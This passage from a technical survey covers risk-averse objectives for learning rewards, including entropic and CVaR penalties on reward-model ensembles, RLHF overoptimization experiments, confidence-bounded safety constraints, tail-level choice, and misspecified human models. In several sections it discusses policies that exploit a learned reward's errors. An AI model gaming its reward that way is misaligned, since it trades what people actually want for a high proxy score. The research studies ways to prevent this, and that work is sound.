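The best choice for the adversary is to make low rewards exponentially more likely, $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, where $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(Q^*/p) = -r/\beta - \log C$ under $Q^*$. Multiplied by $\beta$, this is $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta\log C$, so the two expected rewards cancel and leave

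$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues tried in PG-BROIL, now applied to a single response. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation equals $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and the effective reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

A very large $\beta$ penalizes any change by the adversary so heavily that the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the exact formula approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula reduces to the variance penalty in the Gaussian case.

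The Gaussian version can go badly wrong for a small ensemble. Suppose five reward models score a response 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1, so that the mean is 3 and the estimated variance is 1.5:

| β | Exact entropic reward | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 2.93 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −4.50 |

At the two lower settings, the Gaussian version falls below 1, the lowest score any of the five models gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the Gaussian version as a default, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five scores, with a typical relative error of 71% by their calculation.

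CVaR limits how far the adversary can reweight rewards, whereas the entropic objective penalizes the reweighting. For a Gaussian reward and a 5% tail fraction, the CVaR is $\mu - 2.06\sigma$. Yang and colleagues tested objectives of the form $\mu - k\sigma$, and under the same Gaussian assumption each $k$ they used gives the CVaR of one response's score at some tail fraction. If $\sigma$ doubles, the amount subtracted from $\mu$ doubles under CVaR but quadruples under the entropic objective. Changing the units of the reward therefore doesn't affect how CVaR ranks responses, but it can affect the entropic ranking unless $\beta$ is rescaled too. The entropic objective also requires a lower tail thin enough for the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ to be finite. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavier tails.

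Hahami and colleagues' formula conveniently fixes the size of the penalty using the $\beta$ already in RLHF. But that $\beta$ is there to keep the policy near the reference model, while the penalty's coefficient should reflect distrust of the reward. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used for PPO, the formula multiplies the variance by 50. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with sampled responses, which had no KL coefficient, the best multiplier was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal, but they ran no experiments to test their default.

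Bayes' rule alone doesn't require a penalty for uncertainty. If $e^{r/\beta}$ is read as the probability that a response is good, averaging it over a Gaussian posterior gives an objective of $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which rewards uncertainty. The penalty's minus sign comes from choosing to plan against an adversary.

### One tail per response or one for the whole policy

BROIL first averages a policy's reward under each hypothesis and then looks at the worst hypotheses. The rules above do this in the opposite order: they find the worst hypotheses for each response and then average over responses. The result can never be higher:

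$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_i\, r_i(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_i\,\big[\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, r_i(x,y)\big].$$

This follows from the coherence of CVaR, since the CVaR of a sum is at least the sum of the separate CVaRs.

Suppose a language model doesn't know whether a person likes long or short answers. It gives a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to another, and the two hypotheses are equally likely:

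| | Person likes long answers | Person likes short answers | CVaR at a 20% tail fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, long answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, short answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over both prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking the tail for each response gives the policy a score of 0, while taking it for the whole policy gives 0.5. This choice can change the model's behaviour. If the model could instead give mediocre answers worth 0.3 under both hypotheses, those answers would score higher than the mixture of long and short ones under the per-response rule, but lower under the policy-level rule.

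The per-response score is too pessimistic here because no single person dislikes both answers. But it helps when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The true reward may agree with one reward model about medical questions and another about jokes. Five reward models cannot represent every such combination, but the per-response minimum guards against all of them.

Both rules also have the problem of arbitrary offsets, which here arises separately for each prompt. People compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one model's scores for that prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged but can change which response has the higher minimum score across models.

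*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several language models with direct preference optimization, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each trained model still implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The method centres each model's implied reward by subtracting its average over recorded responses to the same prompt, then takes the minimum across the models for each response.

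No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to optimize a BROIL-style CVaR, which is taken over reward hypotheses for the whole policy. The computation would not be much harder than for per-response rules, which need the same scores, and an engineer could use PG-BROIL's update. A useful test would need more than five reward models, though, because the worst 20% of five is a single model.

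### Tests against a held-out reward model

Experiments with per-response rules usually replace people with a large "gold" reward model, which labels the comparisons used to train smaller reward models and later scores the language model's responses. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between people.

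They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. Using up to 12,500 responses per prompt gave the reward model's errors many chances to affect the choice. For reward models of 44 million parameters, all three ensemble rules improved the final gold score over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). The mean showed overoptimization with noisy labels, but the minimum and the variance penalty showed none. Since the mean also produced these gains, much of the improvement probably came from combining five models rather than from scoring responses conservatively.

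With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A small KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$, was enough and did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$ to avoid overoptimization, which kept the language model so close to its starting point that its gold score was significantly lower. Both methods still helped when the reward model was nearly as large as the language model.

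Yang and colleagues ran a similar test of their Laplace approximation on a 70-million-parameter reward model. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall when $n$ became large. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance considerably reduced this decline, and the two penalties worked about equally well.

These results show that cautious rules can correct a small model's errors in imitating a larger one, but the results can't reveal errors in the gold model itself, because it supplies both the training labels and the final scores. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is too small or its members make similar errors.

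### High-confidence safety constraints

Another approach trains a reward model on judgements of which response is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. It then maximizes the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. *BSO* (2026) describes this kind of constrained optimization as the dominant way to balance helpfulness against harm.

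A limit on the average cost provides no protection for the tail. If 999 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 500, the average is about −0.5, which satisfies a limit of 0. The average is also only an estimate from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the second problem in three steps:

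1. They split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. They train the language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below the threshold.
3. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost from responses to the test prompts. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

If the sample average is approximately normal, the probability that the algorithm returns a model that violates the constraint is at most $\delta$. This is a frequentist guarantee, like those of Thomas and colleagues. As printed, the test in step 3 compares the cost with zero without first subtracting the threshold, so it is correct only when the threshold is zero.

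With $\delta = 0.1$ and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Chittepu and colleagues observed no violations in 30 trials. Even if the trials were independent, this result would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials do not show how well the test catches unsafe candidates. In a separate comparison at five thresholds, with one run each, the method met all five, while the same approach without the margin or the test missed the two strictest.

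GPT-4 also compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on their responses to 100 new prompts. It judged the high-confidence version more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The same version was judged more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares such guarantees with methods that limit the expected rate of violations. These methods have tighter bounds on average but allow occasional violations. Algorithms like Chittepu and colleagues' can certify models they train themselves, but they cannot control a model that someone else has already trained.

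The guarantee assumes that the learned cost model is correct and that future prompts resemble the test prompts. It doesn't cover the worst responses or uncertainty about what people consider harmful. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the training terms that an earlier method used to push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Without them, adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could make a language model that passes the test fail it. To cover uncertainty about harm, an engineer could fix the zero point with examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, then require the language model to pass under every cost model in an ensemble.

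## Choosing the tail level

In BROIL and PG-BROIL, the engineer chooses two numbers. The tail fraction $1-\alpha$ sets how much of the posterior counts as the worst case, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the mean gets relative to that worst case. Both affect how much weight the soft-robust objective gives each reward hypothesis. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and a 5% tail fraction, the objective multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by 0.5 outside the tail and by 10.5 inside it. Cutting the tail fraction to 1% raises the multiplier inside the tail to 50.5 but applies it to only a fifth as much of the posterior. Cutting $\lambda$ to 0.2 instead keeps the 5% tail and shifts weight into it from the other hypotheses, with multipliers of 0.2 outside the tail and 16.2 inside.

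### Levels in published work

Brown and colleagues describe values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1 as typical for risk-sensitive applications. Their BROIL experiments used 0.99 for machine replacement and 0.95 for the grid, and they gave no reason for either value. Brown and colleagues also gave no reason for using the 5% quantile for the Atari bounds from Bayesian REX. Javed and colleagues used values from 0.9 to 0.96. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) goes further into the tail, listing 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 as typical.

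Javed and colleagues do give one practical reason for a high $\alpha$. They report in an appendix that $\lambda$ had little or no effect on the policy's behaviour when $\alpha$ was 0.8 or lower. They don't say which tasks this covers, and it should not be true of all of them. In their pointmass task, a step in the gray region changes the reward by anything from +50 to −500, depending on the hypothesis. The CVaR of that change is:

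| Tail fraction | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of one step in the gray region | −500 | −270 | −135 | −38 | 0 | +5 |

At a 20% tail fraction, the region still looks very harmful. A robot that actually maximized CVaR would go around it unless the detour meant losing an extremely large amount of reward. The lack of effect may therefore come from other tasks or from the unstable updates described earlier.

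### Sweeping the level

An engineer can settle some arguments about the level by calculating the CVaR at every level, which requires sorting the outcomes only once. *Risk minimization in life-cycle oil production optimization* (2018) gives the formula for a sorted list of equally likely profits.

Policies A and B from the section on measuring the tail are a simple test case. A has ten equally likely returns between −15 and 10, and B always returns 5.

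| Tail fraction | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of A | −15 | −4.5 | 2.8 | 5 | 6 |
| CVaR of B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| λ above which A scores higher | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0 | A always does |

The choice of measure matters more here than the choice of tail level. B has the better CVaR at every tail fraction below 80%, so if only CVaR counts, 1% and 5% give the same ranking. A is better on VaR at every tail fraction from 10% upwards, because it returns at least 6 under nine of the ten hypotheses.

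The tail level matters again when the objective also includes the mean. At $\lambda = 0.93$, B scores higher than A at a 10% tail fraction but lower at 20%. A sweep should therefore vary both $\lambda$ and the tail fraction.

It helps to plot each policy as a point, with its mean return on one axis and its CVaR on the other. The engineer can discard any policy if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The remaining points form the efficient frontier. At a 20% tail fraction, A and B are both on it. A robot that picks between them at random can reach any point on the straight line joining them, and along that line CVaR falls by 9.5 units for each unit gained in mean return. At a 50% tail fraction, it falls by only 2.2 units.

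Brown et al. and Javed et al. drew their frontiers by varying $\lambda$ at a fixed $\alpha$. Such a plot can show where a small loss of mean return greatly improves CVaR, as it did in machine replacement. But it doesn't show whether another tail fraction would have led to different policies. The best value of $\lambda$ also depends on the risk measure. In TrashBot, Javed et al. got their best results at $\lambda = 0.8$ with CVaR and at 0.7 with the entropic risk measure.

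Varying $\lambda$ can also miss policies if the robot isn't allowed to randomize. Suppose a third policy has a mean of 5.4 and a CVaR of 0 at a 20% tail fraction. Neither A nor B beats it on both measures, but it never scores highest, because B scores higher than it when $\lambda$ is below 0.926 and A does when $\lambda$ is above 0.882. The engineer can set a minimum CVaR, such as −1, and maximize the mean among the policies that meet it to find such a policy.

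### The loss a user accepts

A user can also discuss a minimum CVaR, because it is the lowest average return they would accept across the worst cases. If they would rather trade mean return against CVaR, $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. One unit of mean return is worth $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ units of CVaR, so someone who chooses $\lambda = 0.8$ would give up a quarter of a unit of mean return to raise the CVaR by 1.

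It is harder to decide how much a rare catastrophe should count. Suppose a policy returns $g$ under every hypothesis except one, which has probability $p$ and lowers the return by $D$. If $p$ is smaller than the tail fraction, the catastrophic hypothesis fills only part of the tail, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = g - \frac{p}{1-\alpha}\,D.$$

The hypothesis enters the CVaR with weight $p/(1-\alpha)$ instead of $p$. Now compare a cautious policy that returns $g - c$ under every hypothesis. CVaR favours the cautious policy when $D$ is larger than $c(1-\alpha)/p$. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1% and caution costs 1 unit, the thresholds are:

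| Objective | Caution is worthwhile if the catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|
| Mean return | 1,000 |
| CVaR, 5% tail fraction | 50 |
| CVaR, 1% tail fraction | 10 |
| CVaR, 0.1% tail fraction or smaller | 1 |

An engineer can also use the table to infer a tail fraction from a user's choices. If a user would give up 1 unit to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50, but not to avoid the same chance of losing less, their choices fit a 5% tail fraction.

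In the bottom row the catastrophe fills the whole tail, so making it more probable would not change the CVaR. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) derives the same limit for designs that might fail. If failure has probability $p$ and costs $K$, the CVaR of that cost is $Kp/(1-\alpha)$ until $p$ reaches the tail fraction $1-\alpha$, and $K$ from then on. The VaR jumps from 0 to $K$ when $p$ exceeds the tail fraction.

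A smaller tail fraction isn't always more informative. At 5%, CVaR gives the same score to a design that fails with 5% probability and one that fails with 50% probability. Javed and colleagues' pointmass task has this problem because they used a 4% tail fraction and gave the −500 hypothesis a probability of 5%. At $\lambda = 0$, the objective would have been the same if that probability had been 90%. The engineer can avoid this by choosing a tail fraction larger than the probabilities they need to distinguish, or by giving the mean some weight.

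### Errors in the posterior's odds

The dual form of CVaR suggests another way to choose the tail level, based on how much the posterior might underestimate the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose the correct probability of each hypothesis is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its posterior probability. Then the policy's mean return under the correct probabilities is at least its CVaR under the posterior. A 5% tail fraction allows for underestimates of up to a factor of 20, and a 1% tail fraction allows for up to a factor of 100.

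An engineer can calculate the tail level from a guess about the error. Suppose two experts propose priors that differ by at most a factor of 3 on any hypothesis. Given the same evidence and likelihood, their posteriors can differ by at most a factor of 9, because the priors contribute a factor of up to 3 and the normalizing constants contribute up to another 3. If the engineer uses one expert's prior and the other expert is right, a tail fraction of 1/9, or about 11%, covers the error.

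Allowing for larger errors in the probabilities requires a much smaller tail. In an earlier example, a poorly chosen prior reduced the probability of a harsh penalty from 10% to 0.01%. Allowing for an error of that size, a factor of 1,000, requires a tail fraction of 0.1%, which is too small to estimate reliably from most sets of posterior samples.

### How many samples are in the tail

With 2,000 independent samples, 100 on average come from the true worst 5% of the posterior, and the number is between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. For the worst 1%, the average is 20 and the range is 11 to 29.

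A 1% CVaR estimate averages the lowest 20 of the 2,000 returns. Those 20 may represent anything from about the worst 0.6% to the worst 1.5% of the posterior. At a nominal 5%, the range is proportionally much narrower, about 4.1% to 6.0%.

The CVaR estimate also becomes less precise as the tail level gets smaller. If the policy's return is normally distributed over the posterior, 2,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations for the mean, 0.06 for the 5% CVaR and 0.10 for the 1% CVaR. A heavier lower tail would make the CVaR errors larger.

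*Simulation Optimization of Risk Measures with Adaptive Risk Levels* (2016) treats the tail fraction times the number of samples as the effective sample size. An effective sample size of 100 therefore takes 10,000 samples at a tail fraction of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%. The paper's algorithm saves computation by starting with a large tail fraction, which needs few samples, and shrinking it as the search converges. PG-BROIL could use a similar schedule, which might also make its early updates less erratic.

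These counts assume independent samples, but samples from an MCMC chain are correlated. If the policy's returns under successive samples have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, 2,000 samples estimate the mean return about as well as 667 independent ones. As a rough guide, this leaves 33 effective samples in a 5% tail and 7 in a 1% tail.

Keeping only one sample in twenty, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari, may not remove enough of the correlation between successive samples. In most of the Atari games, the sampler's proposals move a unit vector of 64 weights by only about 0.04. If the posterior were spread over every direction and the sampler accepted every proposal, returns twenty steps apart would have a correlation of about 0.98. The 9,750 samples that Brown and colleagues kept would then estimate the mean return only as well as about 80 independent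 samples.

The real posterior is narrower, so the chain needs fewer steps to cross it, but rejected proposals slow the chain down. An engineer can measure the correlation directly from the returns of the policy under evaluation. If the tail contains only a handful of effective samples, the engineer can run the chain longer or choose a larger tail fraction.

### The level in bank regulation

Bank regulators set a single tail level for all banks. *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013) describes a plan by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, to replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) at 97.5%. The change in level raises the tail fraction from 1% to 2.5%. The Basel Committee (2016) justified the change of measure in its revised framework as a way to capture tail risk and keep banks adequately capitalized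 during market stress.

The rule is at least as strict as before, despite the larger tail fraction. For a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The new measure is stricter when extreme losses are more common. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed model, the values are 4.54 and 5.04 in the distribution's own units. A tail level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it applies to.

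A shared tail level makes banks comparable and prevents each from picking the level that makes its own risk look smallest. Researchers comparing reward-learning methods could adopt a common tail fraction for the same reasons. But regulators also check how well banks model their risks. Under the Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019), a trading desk whose risk model fails its assessment has to use a standardized calculation, and risks that a bank cannot model well carry a separate capital requirement. These checks are harder to copy for a learned reward, because a bank eventually sees its losses, whereas a robot may never observe how much its behaviour was worth to the person.

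### Is every level arbitrary?

Where regulation doesn't set the tail level, the user has to choose it. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization for Long-Term Contract vs. Spot Allocation Decisions* (2025), which applies CVaR to electricity markets, states that no clear rule exists for setting either $\alpha$ or $\lambda$. It compares them to the weights people assign to multiple objectives. A user who fixes $\alpha$ and varies only $\lambda$ still has to be comfortable with the average profit in the chosen tail.

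Critics can object that a decision shouldn't depend on an arbitrary tail level, and that expected utility doesn't need one. The user rates how bad each outcome would be under each hypothesis, on a single scale, and the engineer maximizes the posterior mean. In the comparison of A and B, the table scores policy A's worst outcome at −15, and A has the higher mean unless the true value is below −25. Someone who knows what that outcome involves may be able to judge whether it is that bad, even if they have no opinion about tail fractions.

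Adding a hypothesis under which two policies have the same return can also reverse which policy has the higher CVaR. At a 50% tail fraction, the CVaR is 2.8 for A and 5 for B. If we add a hypothesis with 50% probability under which both policies return 20, and let the original ten share the other 50%, the worst half of the posterior consists of all ten original hypotheses. The CVaR is then 6 for A and 5 for B. This reversal can't happen with expected utility, because the shared return adds the same amount to both means.

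This is a good argument for stating losses explicitly when the user can. But expected utility needs a scale that is comparable across hypotheses, which demonstrations and preferences often don't provide. It also assumes the posterior's probabilities are accurate. Suppose caution loses 1 unit and a catastrophe with a posterior probability of 0.1% loses 100. The expected loss from the catastrophe is only 0.1, so minimising expected loss means taking the risk. If the true probability is 2%, the expected loss is 2 and caution is the better choice. Using CVaR at a 5% tail fraction multiplies the posterior probability by 20, which leads to caution.

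The tail fraction $1-\alpha$ is easiest to defend as an allowance for errors in the posterior. The engineer can put the severity of each outcome into the returns, choose $1-\alpha$ from the size of the error they suspect, and use $\lambda$ to express how much they trust the posterior as it stands. High stakes are then a reason for a smaller tail fraction only if the returns don't already reflect them. For example, giving a crash a very low return and then shrinking the tail fraction because crashes are serious counts the same harm twice.

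## Errors in the posterior that make a bound false

CVaR at a 5% tail fraction allows for hypotheses whose posterior probability is up to 20 times too low. Ordinary modelling mistakes can cause much larger errors, even if the agent acts in the same environment where the evidence was collected.

### A wrong model of the person

Suppose a person compares ten pairs of trajectories. Under one hypothesis, the trajectory they prefer has a return 1 higher than the other in every pair. Under a second hypothesis, its return is 1 lower. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the odds against the second are now $e^{10\beta}$ to 1. Its probability is about 0.005% at $\beta = 1$ and 12% at $\beta = 0.2$, which is some 2,600 times as high.

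Suppose a policy returns 10 under the favoured hypothesis and −10 under the opposite one. At $\beta = 1$, its 95% bound is 10 and its CVaR at a 5% tail fraction is 9.98. At $\beta = 0.2$, both are −10. The bound switches between 10 and −10 at a $\beta$ of about 0.29, and few engineers could say whether a given person's $\beta$ is above or below that.

The answers give some information about $\beta$. Someone with $\beta = 0.2$ would answer all ten questions consistently only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 4% for someone with $\beta = 1$. But people can also be consistently wrong. Someone who always picks the clip in which the robot moves faster will give answers that agree with each other whatever the returns are. No value of $\beta$ describes this person, because the likelihood treats mistakes as independent.

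### How sensitive is reward inference?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in the first theorem of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any data set, they construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model in every state, but whose true reward is far from the one with the highest likelihood.

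The construction makes the recorded actions much more probable under one reward. In Hong and colleagues' example, it multiplies the probability density by a billion in an interval around the recorded action. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but under the correct model the recorded action is overwhelming evidence for that reward. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

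Their second, more encouraging theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least $c$. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour. They tested this with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and with a policy trained to imitate ten people playing a lunar landing game. In every case the reward error shrank as the model of the demonstrator improved, but each test had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad.

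Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ is the only error in the softmax model that still leaves all policies ranked correctly. To identify just the optimal policies, it is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect demonstrators is not robust to any error.

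The result about $\beta$ is less reassuring for a performance bound, because the bound depends on the reward's scale, while the ranking of policies does not. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also points out that a wrong $\beta$ has the same effect as rescaling the reward. If the real $\beta$ is 0.2 and the engineer assumes 1, the inferred rewards settle at a fifth of their true size, and a policy with a true return of −50 gets a bound close to −10. The proof also requires the inferred reward to be free to change scale, so it doesn't cover Bayesian REX, which fixes the length of the weight vector.

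A second paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. It finds that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. This happens because the harmless terms from the first section, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, cancel along a trajectory only if $\gamma$ is exactly right. If $\Phi$ is 10,000, using a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.991 leaves an extra reward of 10 per step. A small error in the transition probabilities can have a similar effect.

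They also proved that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small changes in what the person does. Two people with slight but opposite preferences both choose almost at random, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the ordinary distance between reward parameters, since two tiny rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite order. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and don't establish how often the concavity condition holds. These criticisms are fair, but Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case over a very wide range of rewards. A prior that limits the size of rewards excludes a $\Phi$ of 10,000, and they acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results. A posterior based on a little near-random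 behaviour would also stay wide enough to include both of the opposite preferences.

None of these three papers measures how often a posterior bound is true. Even a small error in the reward can be serious here, because the posterior gets narrower as data accumulate but the error stays. Suppose the posterior for a policy's return is normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observations, and a wrong model of the person shifts its centre upwards by 0.2:

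| Observations | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the 95% bound holds | 93% | 84% | 36% | almost never |

With ten observations, the error is barely noticeable. With a thousand, the estimated return is still only 0.2 too high, but the bound is nearly always false.

### Better models of people

Reward inference can depend more on knowing how a person errs than on how badly they err. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming a softmax demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ harmed inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because a more distant one was out of view. The softmax assumption instead led to the inference that the nearby reward was not much worse than the distant one.

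According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and their way of acting on it from the same data. The paper avoids assuming a model of behaviour by training on examples of behaviour for which the reward is known. This requires finding such examples and making sure that the new person resembles the people in them.

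Other work keeps the softmax model but varies $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts it for each comparison, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate $\beta$ for each reward feature. If a person seems to have ignored a feature in their first demonstrations, the robot gives those demonstrations a low $\beta$ for that feature and asks for new ones that target it. Both methods require knowing where people go wrong, and the second tunes its high and low $\beta$ values on simulated feedback.

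An engineer who has to guess $\beta$ should probably guess low. Bajgar and colleagues paired four simulated demonstrators, from random to optimal, with four assumed values of $\beta$ and found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was better than overestimating it. In the ten-question example, a low $\beta$ also gives a more cautious bound. But it makes the posterior depend more on the prior, which doesn't help if the prior is wrong.

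### Counting the same evidence several times

Bayesian REX converts a ranking of 12 demonstrations into 66 pairwise preferences and multiplies their probabilities as though each were a separate judgement. But if someone ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows.

The Plackett–Luce model, a standard alternative, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of the 12, then the best of the remaining 11, and so on. To compare the two, suppose that each demonstration's return is 0.04 higher than the next one's and that $\beta = 1$. The rival hypothesis reverses all the returns, so that the last demonstration is really the best. If both hypotheses were equally likely before the ranking:

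| Treatment of the ranking | Log-odds against the reversed hypothesis | Its posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 66 separate preferences | 11.44 | 0.001% |
| 11 successive choices | 2.64 | 6.7% |

The second treatment fills a 5% tail with the reversed hypothesis, while the first gives that hypothesis almost no probability. For $m$ evenly spaced demonstrations, the pairwise log-odds in the first treatment are $(m+1)/3$ times as large as the log-odds in the second, so longer rankings make the problem worse. The right treatment depends on what the person did. Multiplying the probabilities would be reasonable if they judged all 66 pairs separately, without remembering earlier answers.

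Brown and colleagues took their Atari labels from the game score, so the labels contained no mistakes that could be counted more than once. If a person had ranked the 12 demonstrations, misjudging one could have affected up to 11 pairs. They also trained the embedding on the same demonstrations and ranking, in most games by sampling 60,000 pairs of snippets. The sampler then treats the embedding's features as known and uses the ranking again to find the weights, which probably makes the posterior too narrow.

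A simple correction is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of the data. *Posterior contraction under misspecification and heteroscedasticity in non-linear inverse problems* (2026) cites earlier research in which this made posteriors more robust to a wrong model. In the table, a power of 3/13 would reduce 11.44 to 2.64. That power fits only this pair of hypotheses, so the engineer would have to choose the power by testing.

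### Sampler and prior errors

A sampler can also misrepresent a correct posterior. The last section's estimate of how many independent samples a correlated chain is worth assumes that the chain has visited every important region. Suppose the posterior has two peaks, with 90% of the probability around one and 10% around the other, and the rewards between them are a million times less probable. A chain of 200,000 small steps that starts near the larger peak will probably never cross to the smaller one. Its returns will look stable, but if the smaller peak contains the worst returns, the bound will leave out the entire worst 10%.

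Running several chains from widely separated starting points gives some protection. The engineer should compare the quantity of interest, such as the 5% quantile of the policy's return, across the chains. Agreement on the mean reward isn't enough, because chains with different tails can have almost identical means. Brown and colleagues describe a single chain with a random start.

The prior needs a separate check, because even a perfect sampler can't correct a bad prior. Brown and colleagues require the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return, and they justify this by saying that affine transformations of the returns (shifts and rescalings) don't change the ranking likelihood. At a fixed $\beta$, this is true of shifts but not of rescalings. If the preferences can't determine the overall level of the returns, the prior determines it, and a bound on absolute return moves up or down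 with that level.

More data would not fix that, though it can fix some other prior errors. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) infers rewards from a demonstrator who is still learning which of four options is best. When the inference used the wrong variance for the demonstrator's initial beliefs, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds. Using the wrong formula for how the demonstrator turned beliefs into choices produced a separate error, even though the inference was given the exact choice probabilities.

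Where the data provide no evidence, an engineer can compute the bound under several defensible priors and report the lowest. In an earlier example, a 4% prior probability of a harsh penalty for red gave the shortcut a 95% bound of −6. A prior of 10% would give −23. Reporting −23 may be too cautious, but it reflects how much the bound of −6 depended on the prior.

### Whether a bound survives optimization

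Optimizing a policy against a learned reward tends to exploit the reward's errors, so it is natural to expect that optimizing against a posterior makes its bounds false. If the posterior is exact, it doesn't. Given the evidence $D$, the true reward is distributed according to the posterior. An algorithm that chooses a policy $\pi(D)$ using only $D$ learns nothing more about the reward by choosing, so

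$$P\big(\rho(\pi(D), r^*) \ge \hat g(\pi(D), D) \mid D\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

holds for the chosen policy just as it does for any other, however many policies the algorithm tried.

For example, suppose 20 reward hypotheses are equally likely and an engineer is choosing among 20 policies. Each policy returns −10 under a different hypothesis and 10 under the other 19, so every policy has a 95% lower bound of 10. One of these bounds must be false, but the evidence doesn't show which, so whichever policy the engineer picks, its bound has a 5% probability of being false. Any other information the engineer has, such as the person's reaction to a trial run, has to go into the posterior too.

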